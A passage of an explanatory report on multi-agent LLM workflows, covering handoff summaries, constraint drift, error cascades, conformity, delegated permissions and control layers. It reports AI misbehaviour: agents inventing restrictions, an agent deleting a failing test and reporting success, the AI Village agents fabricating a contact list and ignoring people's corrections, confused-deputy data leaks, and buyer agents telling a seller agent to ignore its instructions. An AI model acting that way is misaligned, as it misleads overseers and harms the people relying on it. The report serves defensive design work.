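A small change to the prompt prevented many of the invented restrictions. The original prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, and the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on new tasks. Agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. The wrong approval status in Ma and colleagues' discount workflow was a related error, although several agents contributed to it.

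### Why summaries of summaries lose more

When each agent summarises the previous agent's summary, a detail that one agent leaves out is usually lost to all later agents. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that an agent writes a summary before it knows which questions will arise later. The agent therefore can't tailor the summary to those questions.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of the loss comes from repetition, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. A 300-character note was long enough to state all the rules of any one game, and even the weakest models scored at least 4.6 out of 5 with such a note.

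In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played once each and passed on a 300-character note. Liu then changed one thing at a time. The following scores are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where it lost most.

| What each new player received | Average score out of 5, last four games |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
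| A note written from the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | 4.24 |

The total loss is 2.59 points, the difference between the last and first rows (4.24 − 1.65). Writing the same short note from the full record recovered 1.82 points (3.47 − 1.65), or 70 per cent of the loss. Replacing the player caused almost no loss when the new one could read the full record. Notes written from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the loss with gpt-6-astra, but only 40 per cent with the weaker gpt-5.6-terra.

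Liu asked the writer, gpt-6.1-sol, to revise the previous note or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither instruction recovered much of what was lost. A longer note did help. Liu's explanation is that some rules became clear only after several games, so no single player knew which observations to pass on.

The games are artificial, and most business handoffs concern facts that an agent already knows. The finding matters most for investigations, where the importance of a detail may become clear only later. An agent looking into possible fraud, for example, might think a builder's phone number is unimportant until it appears on a third claim. If the insurer keeps the original documents and lets each agent write its summary from them, a later agent can still connect the claims.

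### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff uses a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue, then passes the request to a booking agent.

In the version without a schema, the chatbot accurately repeats the request in a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, because most travellers are. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

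In the version with a schema, the handoff has fields for the departure airport and cabin class, and both are empty. The booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor. This works because someone anticipated that both details would matter and because the chatbot left the fields empty. If the chatbot had guessed the head office airport, the handoff would have looked complete and the contractor would still have been booked on the wrong flight.

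For the garage claim, the insurer could extend the basic claim record with the source of each finding, the status of the decision and any open conditions. Suppose the assessor finds that the customer's cover for outbuildings lapsed in March, but she says she renewed it. The assessor might pass on this record:

| Field | Entry | What software can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
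| Claim and policy | Claim number, policy number | Both exist and belong to the same customer | Whether another policy also covers the damage |
| Incident date | 14 June | It is a valid date | Whether the tree fell that day |
| Amount claimed | 4,000 dollars | It is a positive number and matches the quote | Whether the repair should cost that much |
| Supporting documents | Photographs, builder's quote | The files exist and open | Whether the photographs show her garage |
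| Source of the coverage finding | Policy record, current version | The cited version exists and is the latest | Whether the assessor read it correctly |
| Decision status | Referred to a person, not approved | The entry is on the permitted list | Whether referral was the right decision |
| Open condition | Don't pay until the policy team confirms the renewal; meanwhile, ask the team for confirmation | The stop status, condition, authority and fallback are all filled in | Whether there are other conditions that nobody listed |

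A schema checks only the form of the record, such as whether a date is valid or a field is empty. The software has to consult another source to confirm that a policy exists or that a document is the latest version. Neither check can show that the assessor interpreted the policy correctly.

The permitted values also matter, because an agent can't accurately record a referral if the only choices for decision status are "approved" and "refused". And if the payment agent can ignore the open condition, recording it won't prevent payment. The insurer would need a runtime check that blocks payment while the condition remains open, and a rule on which permissions pass from one agent to the next.

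The experimental evidence for using fixed fields is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, compression that kept fixed fields weakened or lost the requirement in 27.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 97.2 per cent for repeated compression. None of the 72 episodes with fixed fields ended in a forbidden action. But Liu's ledger barely helped, and extra approval fields didn't reduce the number of wrong emails in Ma and colleagues' discount workflow. Fixed fields seem to work best when the writer already knows the requirement and there is a field for it.

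### Constraint drift

A requirement can lose its effect at many points besides a handoff. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term constraint drift for "the loss of operational force" of a safety constraint as a workflow runs. By the paper's definition, a constraint has force if the agent has that constraint when it acts, the constraint applies to the authority behind the action, software can check the action against the constraint, and someone can later reconstruct what happened.

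They distinguish five kinds of drift, which can overlap:

| Kind of drift | Example from a coding workflow |
|---|---|
| Memory | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority | Permission to read the production settings becomes permission to edit them |
| Information flow | A secret key appears in a message between agents |
| Accountability | The log records a deletion but not who authorised it |
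| Pressure to succeed | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

They propose storing important constraints outside the agents' conversation, each with an identity, a version, a scope and an expiry date. Before a critical action, software would check that the agent was working from the current version, that its authority covered the action and that the action met every active constraint. It would then allow or block the action and record why. A bad summary could still mislead an agent about the vendor document, but the software would block the agent from sending it without approval.

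Li and colleagues tested privacy protections on 4,979 recorded traces from AgentLeak, a privacy test for groups of agents. Without protection, private information leaked in the final output in 27.2 per cent of traces and in messages between agents in 68.8 per cent. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 2.9 per cent but had no effect on leaks in messages. Checking each message and shared memory entry cut leaks in messages to 3.3 per cent.

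The researchers applied these checks to old traces, so the results don't show how live agents would respond if software removed part of a message. The strictest policy they tried blocked every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the permitted information from the final output. A more selective policy kept the permitted information and held forbidden disclosures to 1.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague for software to enforce and may need a person's judgement. Constraints can also conflict, for instance when auditors want to keep a record that must be deleted under privacy rules. Their proposal would make such a conflict visible, but someone would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

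### Taking over half-finished work

An agent that takes over partway through a task needs information about what its predecessor has done. For *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave the unfinished work to three successor models. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the full log of earlier work, a free-form summary or structured notes.

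With any of the three kinds of record, the typical successor needed 20 to 59 per cent fewer steps. The gains in solved tasks were smaller and depended on the model. For instance, when a Qwen model took over from another, it solved 46.4 per cent of tasks with only the files, 51.4 per cent with a summary and 50.8 per cent with structured notes. Structured notes had no consistent advantage over free-form summaries. Successors with only the files needed the most steps when the earlier agent had already seen a test fail and tried to fix the problem, because the files didn't show what had failed.

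Repeating a payment loses money, whereas a coding agent that repeats a test mostly wastes time. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice to pay and the payment goes through, but another model takes over before the receipt has gone out. The new model mustn't pay again or switch to another invoice, and it can't report success until the receipt arrives.

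Deng and colleagues' method separates fixed progress from open obligations:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system compares the original request with the choices and transactions so far. It writes a contract that lists what must stay as it is (the chosen invoice and the payment) and what remains to be done (delivery of the receipt).
2. The successor proposes a plan for all the remaining work, using a copy of the system where possible. It can't change the contract.
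3. Software compares the whole plan with the contract before allowing any change to the live system. It rejects a plan that pays twice or has no step for sending the receipt.
4. The software carries out the plan and accepts the task as complete only when the live system returns evidence for every obligation.

Writing the contract before the plan matters because the plan alone doesn't show what its author forgot. Checking each proposed action would stop a second payment but wouldn't catch a missing delivery step. If the contract already exists, the software can compare the plan with it to look for omissions.

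The researchers tested the method on five sets of tasks in which the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini started and GPT-5.5 could take over. When GPT-5.5 simply continued from where GPT-5.4-mini stopped, the average success rate was 58.9 per cent, almost the same as when GPT-5.4-mini did everything. With the full method, it was 70.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 working alone from the start reached 69.6 per cent but cost nearly three times as much.

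The contract can be incomplete. In an audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. The six omissions were updates that the request implied but did not name. Later checks blocked four of these cases, but in the other two the system reported success even though the work was unfinished.

The method also doesn't undo changes if a plan fails partway. In the garage claim, if the payment succeeds but the confirmation to the customer fails, the next agent needs a new contract that lists the payment as done and the confirmation as still to be sent.

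## How do mistakes and false agreement spread among agents?

Suppose five agents work in a chain, and each does its step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five steps succeed in about 77 per cent of cases (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). With 20 such steps, the figure falls to about 36 per cent.

A real chain can do better because later agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each agent introduces errors into 5 per cent of the correct records it receives but corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If *c* is the share of records that are correct after any step, the share after the next step is 0.95*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*). After five steps, 87 per cent of records are correct, and the share stays above 85 per cent however long the chain becomes.

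Shared errors reduce this advantage. If the later agents tend to misread the same policy clause as the first agent, they correct fewer of its mistakes, and with no corrections the chain falls back to 77 per cent. The result can be even lower if the 95 per cent comes from tests with complete and accurate input, because handoffs may omit or distort information.

Reid and colleagues use the term cascading reliability failure for an error that one agent makes and the next accepts as valid input. In a false consensus, several agents agree on a wrong conclusion. They may have made the same mistake separately, or one may have followed another.

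### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the insurer has two agents review every payout, and each misses 10 per cent of the faults. The share that both miss is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second reviewer also misses. For 1,000 faulty payouts, the result could be any of these:

| How the reviewers' misses overlap | First reviewer misses | Both miss |
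|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 (1%) |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 50 (5%) |
| They miss exactly the same faults | 100 | 100 (10%) |

Each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faulty payouts in all three rows, so testing them separately can't show which row applies. To find out, the insurer has to give both reviewers the same faulty payouts and count how many both miss.

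### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents correct earlier ones. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and gave its own answer, and a critic gave the final answer. The 673 questions covered programming, logic and school or university entrance exams. Barrak ran them through eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model.

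The paper reports accuracy as percentages, which imply these totals:

| Planner's model | Wrong answers from the planner | Wrong answers at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 403 of 1,346 (30%) | 235 (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 308 of 2,019 (15%) | 258 (13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 190 of 2,019 (9%) | 190–199 (9–10%) |

The last figure is a range because the paper gives two accuracies for one arrangement. Overall, the number of wrong answers fell by a little under a quarter between the planner and the end of the chain. It fell by 42 per cent after the weakest planner, GPT-4o, but not at all after the strongest, Gemini. The questions Gemini got wrong were probably hard for the other agents too.

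Reid and colleagues cite this study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, but this may understate how much they correct. The study's highest repair rate, 10 per cent with Claude as executor, appears to be a share of all the questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly.

Correction may still be rarer in a business workflow. Barrak's executor and critic had the original question, so they could solve it from scratch. The payment agent on the garage claim doesn't receive the photographs or the policy, so it can't redo the assessor's work.

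Barrak also compared this chain with a simpler one without structured handoffs, and attributes large gains to the structure. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61 to 98 per cent. But Claude got 96 per cent right as the planner, before any other agent had contributed, and only 54 per cent when it worked alone with a different set-up. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the planner's prompt or answer format, not from agents correcting one another. On the logic questions, the structure changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

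### When two models give the same wrong answer

A company might hope to avoid shared errors by using different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. They took questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

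The 60 per cent figure is how often two reviewers agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose two agents assess the same 1,000 claims, and software sends a claim to a person whenever their answers differ. If both are wrong on 50 claims and agree on 60 per cent of those, 30 wrong answers pass and the other 20 claims go to a person. If both are wrong on only 10 claims, 6 wrong answers pass. Kim, Garg and colleagues' figure can't be used to estimate how often both agents will be wrong in a given workflow. It also may not carry over to insurance claims, where wrong answers don't come from a list of three.

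When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Comparing answers is therefore less likely to reveal the error when two strong models are both wrong. More accurate models don't necessarily share more mistakes in total, because they make fewer mistakes.

The same problem affects an LLM that judges other models by comparing their answers with its own. If the judge made the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' tests, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

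Shared errors also weaken majority votes. If three assessors are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this kind of vote with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

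For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. Each weaker model's vote also counted as much as the best model's, so shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse.

### Agents that follow the group

The models in those tests never saw one another's answers. When agents can see them, a model may give up a correct answer because the others disagree. Researchers call this conformity. Two 2025 studies, by Zhu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues, found it in LLMs. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reproduced both results and extended them to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

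Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading replies attributed to up to four other agents. The researchers wrote these replies themselves so they could control how many were wrong. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that a model changed to the group's wrong answer.

| What the other agents said | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of obscure facts |
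|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give the same wrong answer, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All give it and say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All give it with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The wrong answer was less persuasive when stated with certainty and slightly more persuasive when accompanied by a short reason. An assessor that gives a reason for a wrong figure may therefore mislead the next agent more than one that gives only the figure.

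Lucky guesses inflate these rates, because a model is more likely to abandon an answer it guessed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single agent contradicted it. A unanimous group still overturned 14.7 per cent of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4 per cent on hard science.

On general knowledge, the rate ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent across models. Models that knew more about a subject conformed less, but larger models didn't conform less than smaller ones. Weng and colleagues, as summarised in *CONCAT* (2026), found instead that larger models hold to their original judgments better.

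Following the group also corrects mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo's models switched from a wrong answer to a unanimous group's right one in 59.6 per cent of cases on general knowledge and 94.3 per cent on obscure facts. They were less likely to give up a right answer when the group was wrong.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached the opposite conclusion with four small models and six simulated agents. When three agents gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong ones. Models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their right answers when all six agents gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

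Part of this gap comes from the design. The right answer already had the most support in the divided group, so making the group unanimously right changed less than making it unanimously wrong. The questions that models had got wrong were also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. In both studies, a group could move a model in either direction, but the results differ on which effect is stronger.

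All of these replies were scripted, so the experiments can't show how often agents in a real discussion would reach a false consensus. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fitted a statistical model to actual group discussions and found that LLMs followed their peers more closely than people did when revising their answers. This helps when the majority has the better answer, but otherwise the group can quickly lose the best answer any member had.

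### The 93-person contact list

The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Agents built on models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer, email and lasting memory. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco and lost several days of work because of a contact list that never existed, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

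1. The agent running OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up.
2. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file instead, with a name that described it as an export of the 93-person mailing list.
3. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts. People in the chat told them repeatedly that the file didn't exist and never had, but the agents kept searching.
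4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The result contained only the agents and the help desk.

The agents ran for two hours a day, so the search took up about eight hours of each agent's working time. AI Digest says the search ended when the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, while Reid and colleagues say it ended when a person stepped in. The event still took place, with 23 people.

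When an agent invents a claim in a chat message, the only support for it is that agent's word. Once the file existed, the other agents could find something with the right name and treat it as separate evidence, although it came from the same invention. They also tended to write o3's claims into their memories. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar problem in the Village, where repeated summaries can leave only a conclusion, without the record another agent would need to check it.

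In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement" and calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. It shows that a false belief can spread this way, but not how often. The models are also old, and Tekofsky reports that newer ones from late 2025 fabricated far less and stayed on task longer, and that GPT-5.2 hadn't invented resources as o3 did.

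Agents may also start to work together spontaneously. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites an investigation that reported this after a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, though the case did not involve an ordinary business workflow.

### Would different models help?

Reid and colleagues recommend a mix of models, but they note that the Village already had one. Its agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all four still searched for the list.

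Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that changing supplier may do little to reduce shared mistakes. After accounting for accuracy, they found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and by about 7 on the second. On the second leaderboard, sharing the same architecture added another 8 points.

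Barrak's study seems more encouraging because a mix of models gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o alone, but the improvement may come from a better model and not from the variety. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer as planner about 40 per cent of the time. When it also filled the other two roles, 23 per cent of the final answers were wrong, compared with 9 per cent when Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic. Gemini working alone was wrong on 8 per cent.

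The insurer could find out by testing two candidates for second reviewer on the payouts that its first reviewer got wrong. The candidate that catches more of those errors is the better choice, even if it misses more faults overall, as long as the first reviewer catches the faults in the other payouts.

### First answers in isolation

Reid and colleagues also suggest having agents answer before they see one another's answers. Three assessors could separately submit an amount for the garage repair, so none could start from another's figure.

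Having models answer alone protects only their first answers. In experiments by Hussain and Nielbo and by Qu and colleagues, the models first answered alone, but many later changed a right answer. The workflow therefore has to use the separate answers, for example by counting them as votes or by sending a claim to a person when the answers differ. If the assessors discuss the claim and only the final figure counts, their independent judgments may be lost.

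A company that bans discussion altogether loses the chance for an agent with a good argument to correct the majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare discussion with a vote on the agents' separate answers. Which does better depends on how often agents withhold disagreement and how accurate they are alone. Neither will help much if all the assessors misread the policy in the same way.

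### Labels and prompts

Reid and colleagues suggest labels that record who created a piece of information and on what evidence. In the Village, such a label might have included a note that Sonnet had created the empty file at o3's request and without a source. That would have given the other agents a reason to doubt the file.

But agents may also respond to a label that has nothing to do with the evidence. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants and varied only the description of those participants. Without labels, the models followed the participants in 13.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers arbitrarily assigned the models and participants to a blue or a green group, the models followed participants from their own group in 16.4 per cent of cases and those from the other group in 4.2 per cent.

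The figure was lower because the models discounted the answer based on a meaningless label, without checking anything. They might discount a right answer for the same reason. Describing the other participants as safety-aligned changed how often models followed them overall, but the models still preferred their own group. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the labels' effect.

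Job titles cause similar problems. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models moved towards answers from agents with titles such as "research director", whether those answers were right or wrong. Labelling an answer with its source document, the document's date and who checked it would at least give the next agent something to verify, though none of these experiments tested such labels.

Reid and colleagues also list three prompt changes that might reduce conformity. Hussain and Nielbo tested versions of all three, along with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage-point changes on general knowledge questions.

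| Change | Keeps a right answer when the group is wrong | Adopts a right answer when the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add a dissenting agent with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Shorten the context so that the majority's answer stands out less | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Ask the model to reconsider its position | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Ask the model to reason before it answers | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first three made models more stubborn, so they rejected good corrections as well as bad ones. Reasoning was the exception, although neither of its overall changes was statistically significant. It clearly helped in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. There, models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted good corrections 9.6 points more often. Reasoning made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall.

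The smaller models in Qu and colleagues' study benefited less from reasoning. It made them abandon fewer right answers when the whole group was wrong, but not when the group was divided.

### Checks outside the conversation

These results suggest that an agent needs some way to check an answer without relying on the other agents. Qu and colleagues recommend verifying answers instead of only counting them. Hussain and Nielbo predict that looking up a fact or using a software tool would work even where reasoning doesn't, but they haven't tested this.

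On the garage claim, software can recalculate the payout and look up in the policy system whether the cover for outbuildings had lapsed. A second agent could phone the builder to confirm the quote. These checks don't rely on what the assessor wrote, but if the policy system is out of date, the assessor and the lookup will both be wrong.

A correct check must also change what the agents do next. People told the agents in the Village several times that the list didn't exist, but the agents carried on because the file was still there and nothing forced them to stop. Someone could have deleted the file or marked it as unsupported, and removed the claim from the agents' saved memories, so that the next agent to look wouldn't count it as evidence again.

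## How should permissions and automatic checks work when agents delegate?

When one agent asks another to act on its behalf, the action should go ahead only if it falls within the rights of the person behind the request, the task that person delegated, and the receiving agent's own permissions. Software outside the models should check this before each sensitive action. A spending cap also needs a shared record that reserves the money before any agent pays it.

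### The confused deputy

Suppose a manager asks her assistant agent for a report on her team's absences this year. The assistant can't open the personnel database, so it asks a personnel agent, which can read every employee's file. The personnel agent returns the dates of the absences and the medical reasons for them. The manager has no right to see the medical reasons, but the assistant puts both in the report.

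The personnel agent is a confused deputy because it has used its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Reid and colleagues note that the problem isn't specific to AI, but they consider LLM agents particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. Ma and colleagues' specialist agents disclosed restricted data this way in most runs.

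The assistant's own lack of database access is no reason to refuse, since that is why it delegated. What matters is the overlap of three sets. Let *R* be the information the manager may see, *T* the information her task covers, and *A* the information the personnel agent may read. Then:

allowed = *R* ∩ *T* ∩ *A*

The symbol ∩ means the items that sets have in common, so the personnel agent may release only items that belong to all three sets.

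| Information | Manager may see it | Task covers it | Personnel agent may read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of her team's absences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Medical reasons for the absences | No | Yes | Yes | Withhold |
| Her team's salaries | Yes | No | Yes | Withhold |
| Contractors' absences, kept in another system | Yes | Yes | No | Withhold; ask the agent for that system |

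Checking only the personnel agent's permissions would release the first three rows. Checking the manager's rights as well would withhold the medical reasons but still release the salaries, which could then reach everyone who reads the report.

The database should apply these limits before the personnel agent's model receives any data. Once a model has read that someone was in hospital, it can paraphrase the fact in ways that a filter on its answer may miss.

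### Whose authority is the agent using?

Each request to the database must identify both the manager, whose rights apply, and the assistant acting for her. Many agents instead log in as the user, so the log shows the manager opening the file herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation. The agent sends an access token, a digital pass, with each request. The token names the manager and the assistant in separate fields, so the database can apply her rights and still record which agent acted.

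Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. If ten copies share one account, no one can tell from the log which copy opened a file.

*Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often take the shortcut of giving agents their own passwords or long-lasting keys. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a log or settings file can use it. Short-lived tokens that work with only one service limit the damage. A company can also tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the agent, which makes a stolen token much harder to use.

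Permissions are harder to set for agents that serve a whole team. If the personnel agent answers the manager in a channel that her staff can read, checking only her permissions could expose information that her staff aren't allowed to see. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, but found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

### Narrower permissions at each step

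Each delegation should pass on only the authority that the next task needs. The manager is allowed to see her team's absences, salaries and appraisals, but she gives the assistant access only to this year's absence dates. If the personnel agent then asks a third agent to draw a chart, that agent should receive only the monthly totals it needs, with no names and no access to the database, so that a mistake it makes can expose very little.

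South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. With token exchange, the agent asks a central server for a more limited token before it delegates. This adds a delay at each step, but the company controls the policy in one place and can withdraw access more easily. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting the server. This suits fast-changing networks of agents, but it is difficult to withdraw tokens that agents have already passed on.

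Reid and colleagues point out that an agent that can launch others might get around these limits by giving a new agent permissions that it lacks itself, then delegating the forbidden action to the new agent. The software that creates agents therefore has to ensure that a new agent never receives more authority than its creator is allowed to delegate.

### When permission ends during a task

Suppose the manager moves to another department on Tuesday, while her agents are still working on the report. If the software checked her rights only on Monday, the personnel agent could still retrieve her old team's files on Wednesday. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They also recommend that a change in permissions interrupt work in progress.

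Withdrawing permission along a chain of agents is harder than granting it. South calls revocation "largely unsolved", because cancelling the assistant's access doesn't automatically cancel tokens it has passed to others. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify one another of such changes in near real time, but every system in the chain has to act on the notice. If the notice arrives late, a limit on the number of uses helps, because a token that permits three lookups can't be used for a fourth, however fast the agent works. None of these measures can recall information an agent has already received.

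Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents. An orchestrator that crashes may never pass the signal on, so they also suggest limiting how long each agent can run and how many can run at once.

A company that permanently retires an agent also has to delete the agent's account. South warns that an agent with revoked access may keep its registration and trusted links to other systems, which an attacker could later exploit.

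### What the standards cover

Companies can build much of this with existing standards. South finds that OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, works well for agents inside one organisation while the user is present. It may not be enough when agents work across organisations, keep running after the user leaves, or act for several people at once.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists several standards that could apply to agents. The table combines these with other standards that South and NIST describe.

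| Standard | What it provides | What it doesn't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Tokens that grant limited access to a service | Narrower permissions at every delegation, unless developers add an extension such as token exchange |
| OpenID Connect | Proof of who the user is | Whether that user may take a particular action |
| SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running software | What the software may do; identities also don't extend easily to organisations with separate infrastructure |
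| SCIM | Creating, updating and deleting accounts across systems | Login checks or permissions |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connections between models and tools, with OAuth for access | How the tool's server proves its authority to the system behind it |
| Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) | Messages and tasks between agents, with an outline for authentication | Limits on what agents further down the chain may do |
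| AuthZEN | A common way for software to ask a policy service for a decision | The content of the policy |

The entries for MCP and A2A reflect South's account from October 2025, and both protocols may have changed since. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that addresses the gap in the first row most directly, by carrying details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. None of the standards in the table keeps a running total of what several agents have spent.

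NIST's work is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper in February 2026, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still listed the status as soliciting comments.

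The concept paper proposes a practice guide with worked examples, so even the finished project would give companies guidance without enforcing anything. The initial work leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

### Checks outside the model

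A token shows what an agent may do, but some software has to check each request against it. South recommends dividing this work between two components. An enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the payment system, intercepts each request. A separate decision service applies the company's policy to determine whether the gateway lets the request through. The agent's model can't skip the check or reinterpret the policy, as long as every route to the payment system passes through the gateway.

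The Organizational Control Layer, designed by Shi and colleagues, works on this principle. An agent proposes an action as structured data, and software compares it with rules on roles, policies and prices. The software can approve the action, revise it, block it or escalate it to a higher authority, and it logs the decision. In their experiment, escalation triggered an automatic revision. For example, if the seller's agent offered 85 dollars and the minimum was 90, the software raised the offer to 90 dollars.

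The researchers tested a seller agent against 50 simulated buyers that an LLM had helped to create. Some buyers invented personal crises to get a lower price, some tried to obtain the seller's bank details, and some told the agent to ignore its instructions. With GPT-5.4 and no control layer, the agent reached a deal in 94 per cent of negotiations, but only 12 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal without a violation. With the control layer, 96 per cent ended in a valid deal, and the researchers observed no violations.

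A separate set of runs compared different kinds of control:

| Control | Violations | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Policy reminders in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Minimum price check only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Standard monitor that checks each action | 0% | 62% | 8.4 |
| Control layer without revisions | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

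Reminders in the prompt didn't help against these buyers. Blocking alone prevented violations, but many negotiations then ended without a deal. Automatic revision accounts for most of the difference in completed deals.

A comparison with ToolGuard, which turns written policies into checking code, gave a similar result. Both systems prevented every observed violation, but the control layer reached valid deals in all negotiations, while ToolGuard did so in 60 per cent. ToolGuard could only allow or block an offer and gave the agent one retry, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of revision. Shi and colleagues don't claim that ToolGuard is inherently weaker.

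The effect on delay depended on the model. Average negotiation time fell from 38.8 to 18.5 seconds with GPT-5.4 and from 76.1 to 69.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1, because the agents needed fewer rounds. It rose from 65.5 to 69.4 seconds with Qwen 3.5, which already finished in 2.4 rounds. A company whose agents take a single action, such as issuing a refund, would probably see some added delay because there are no rounds to cut.

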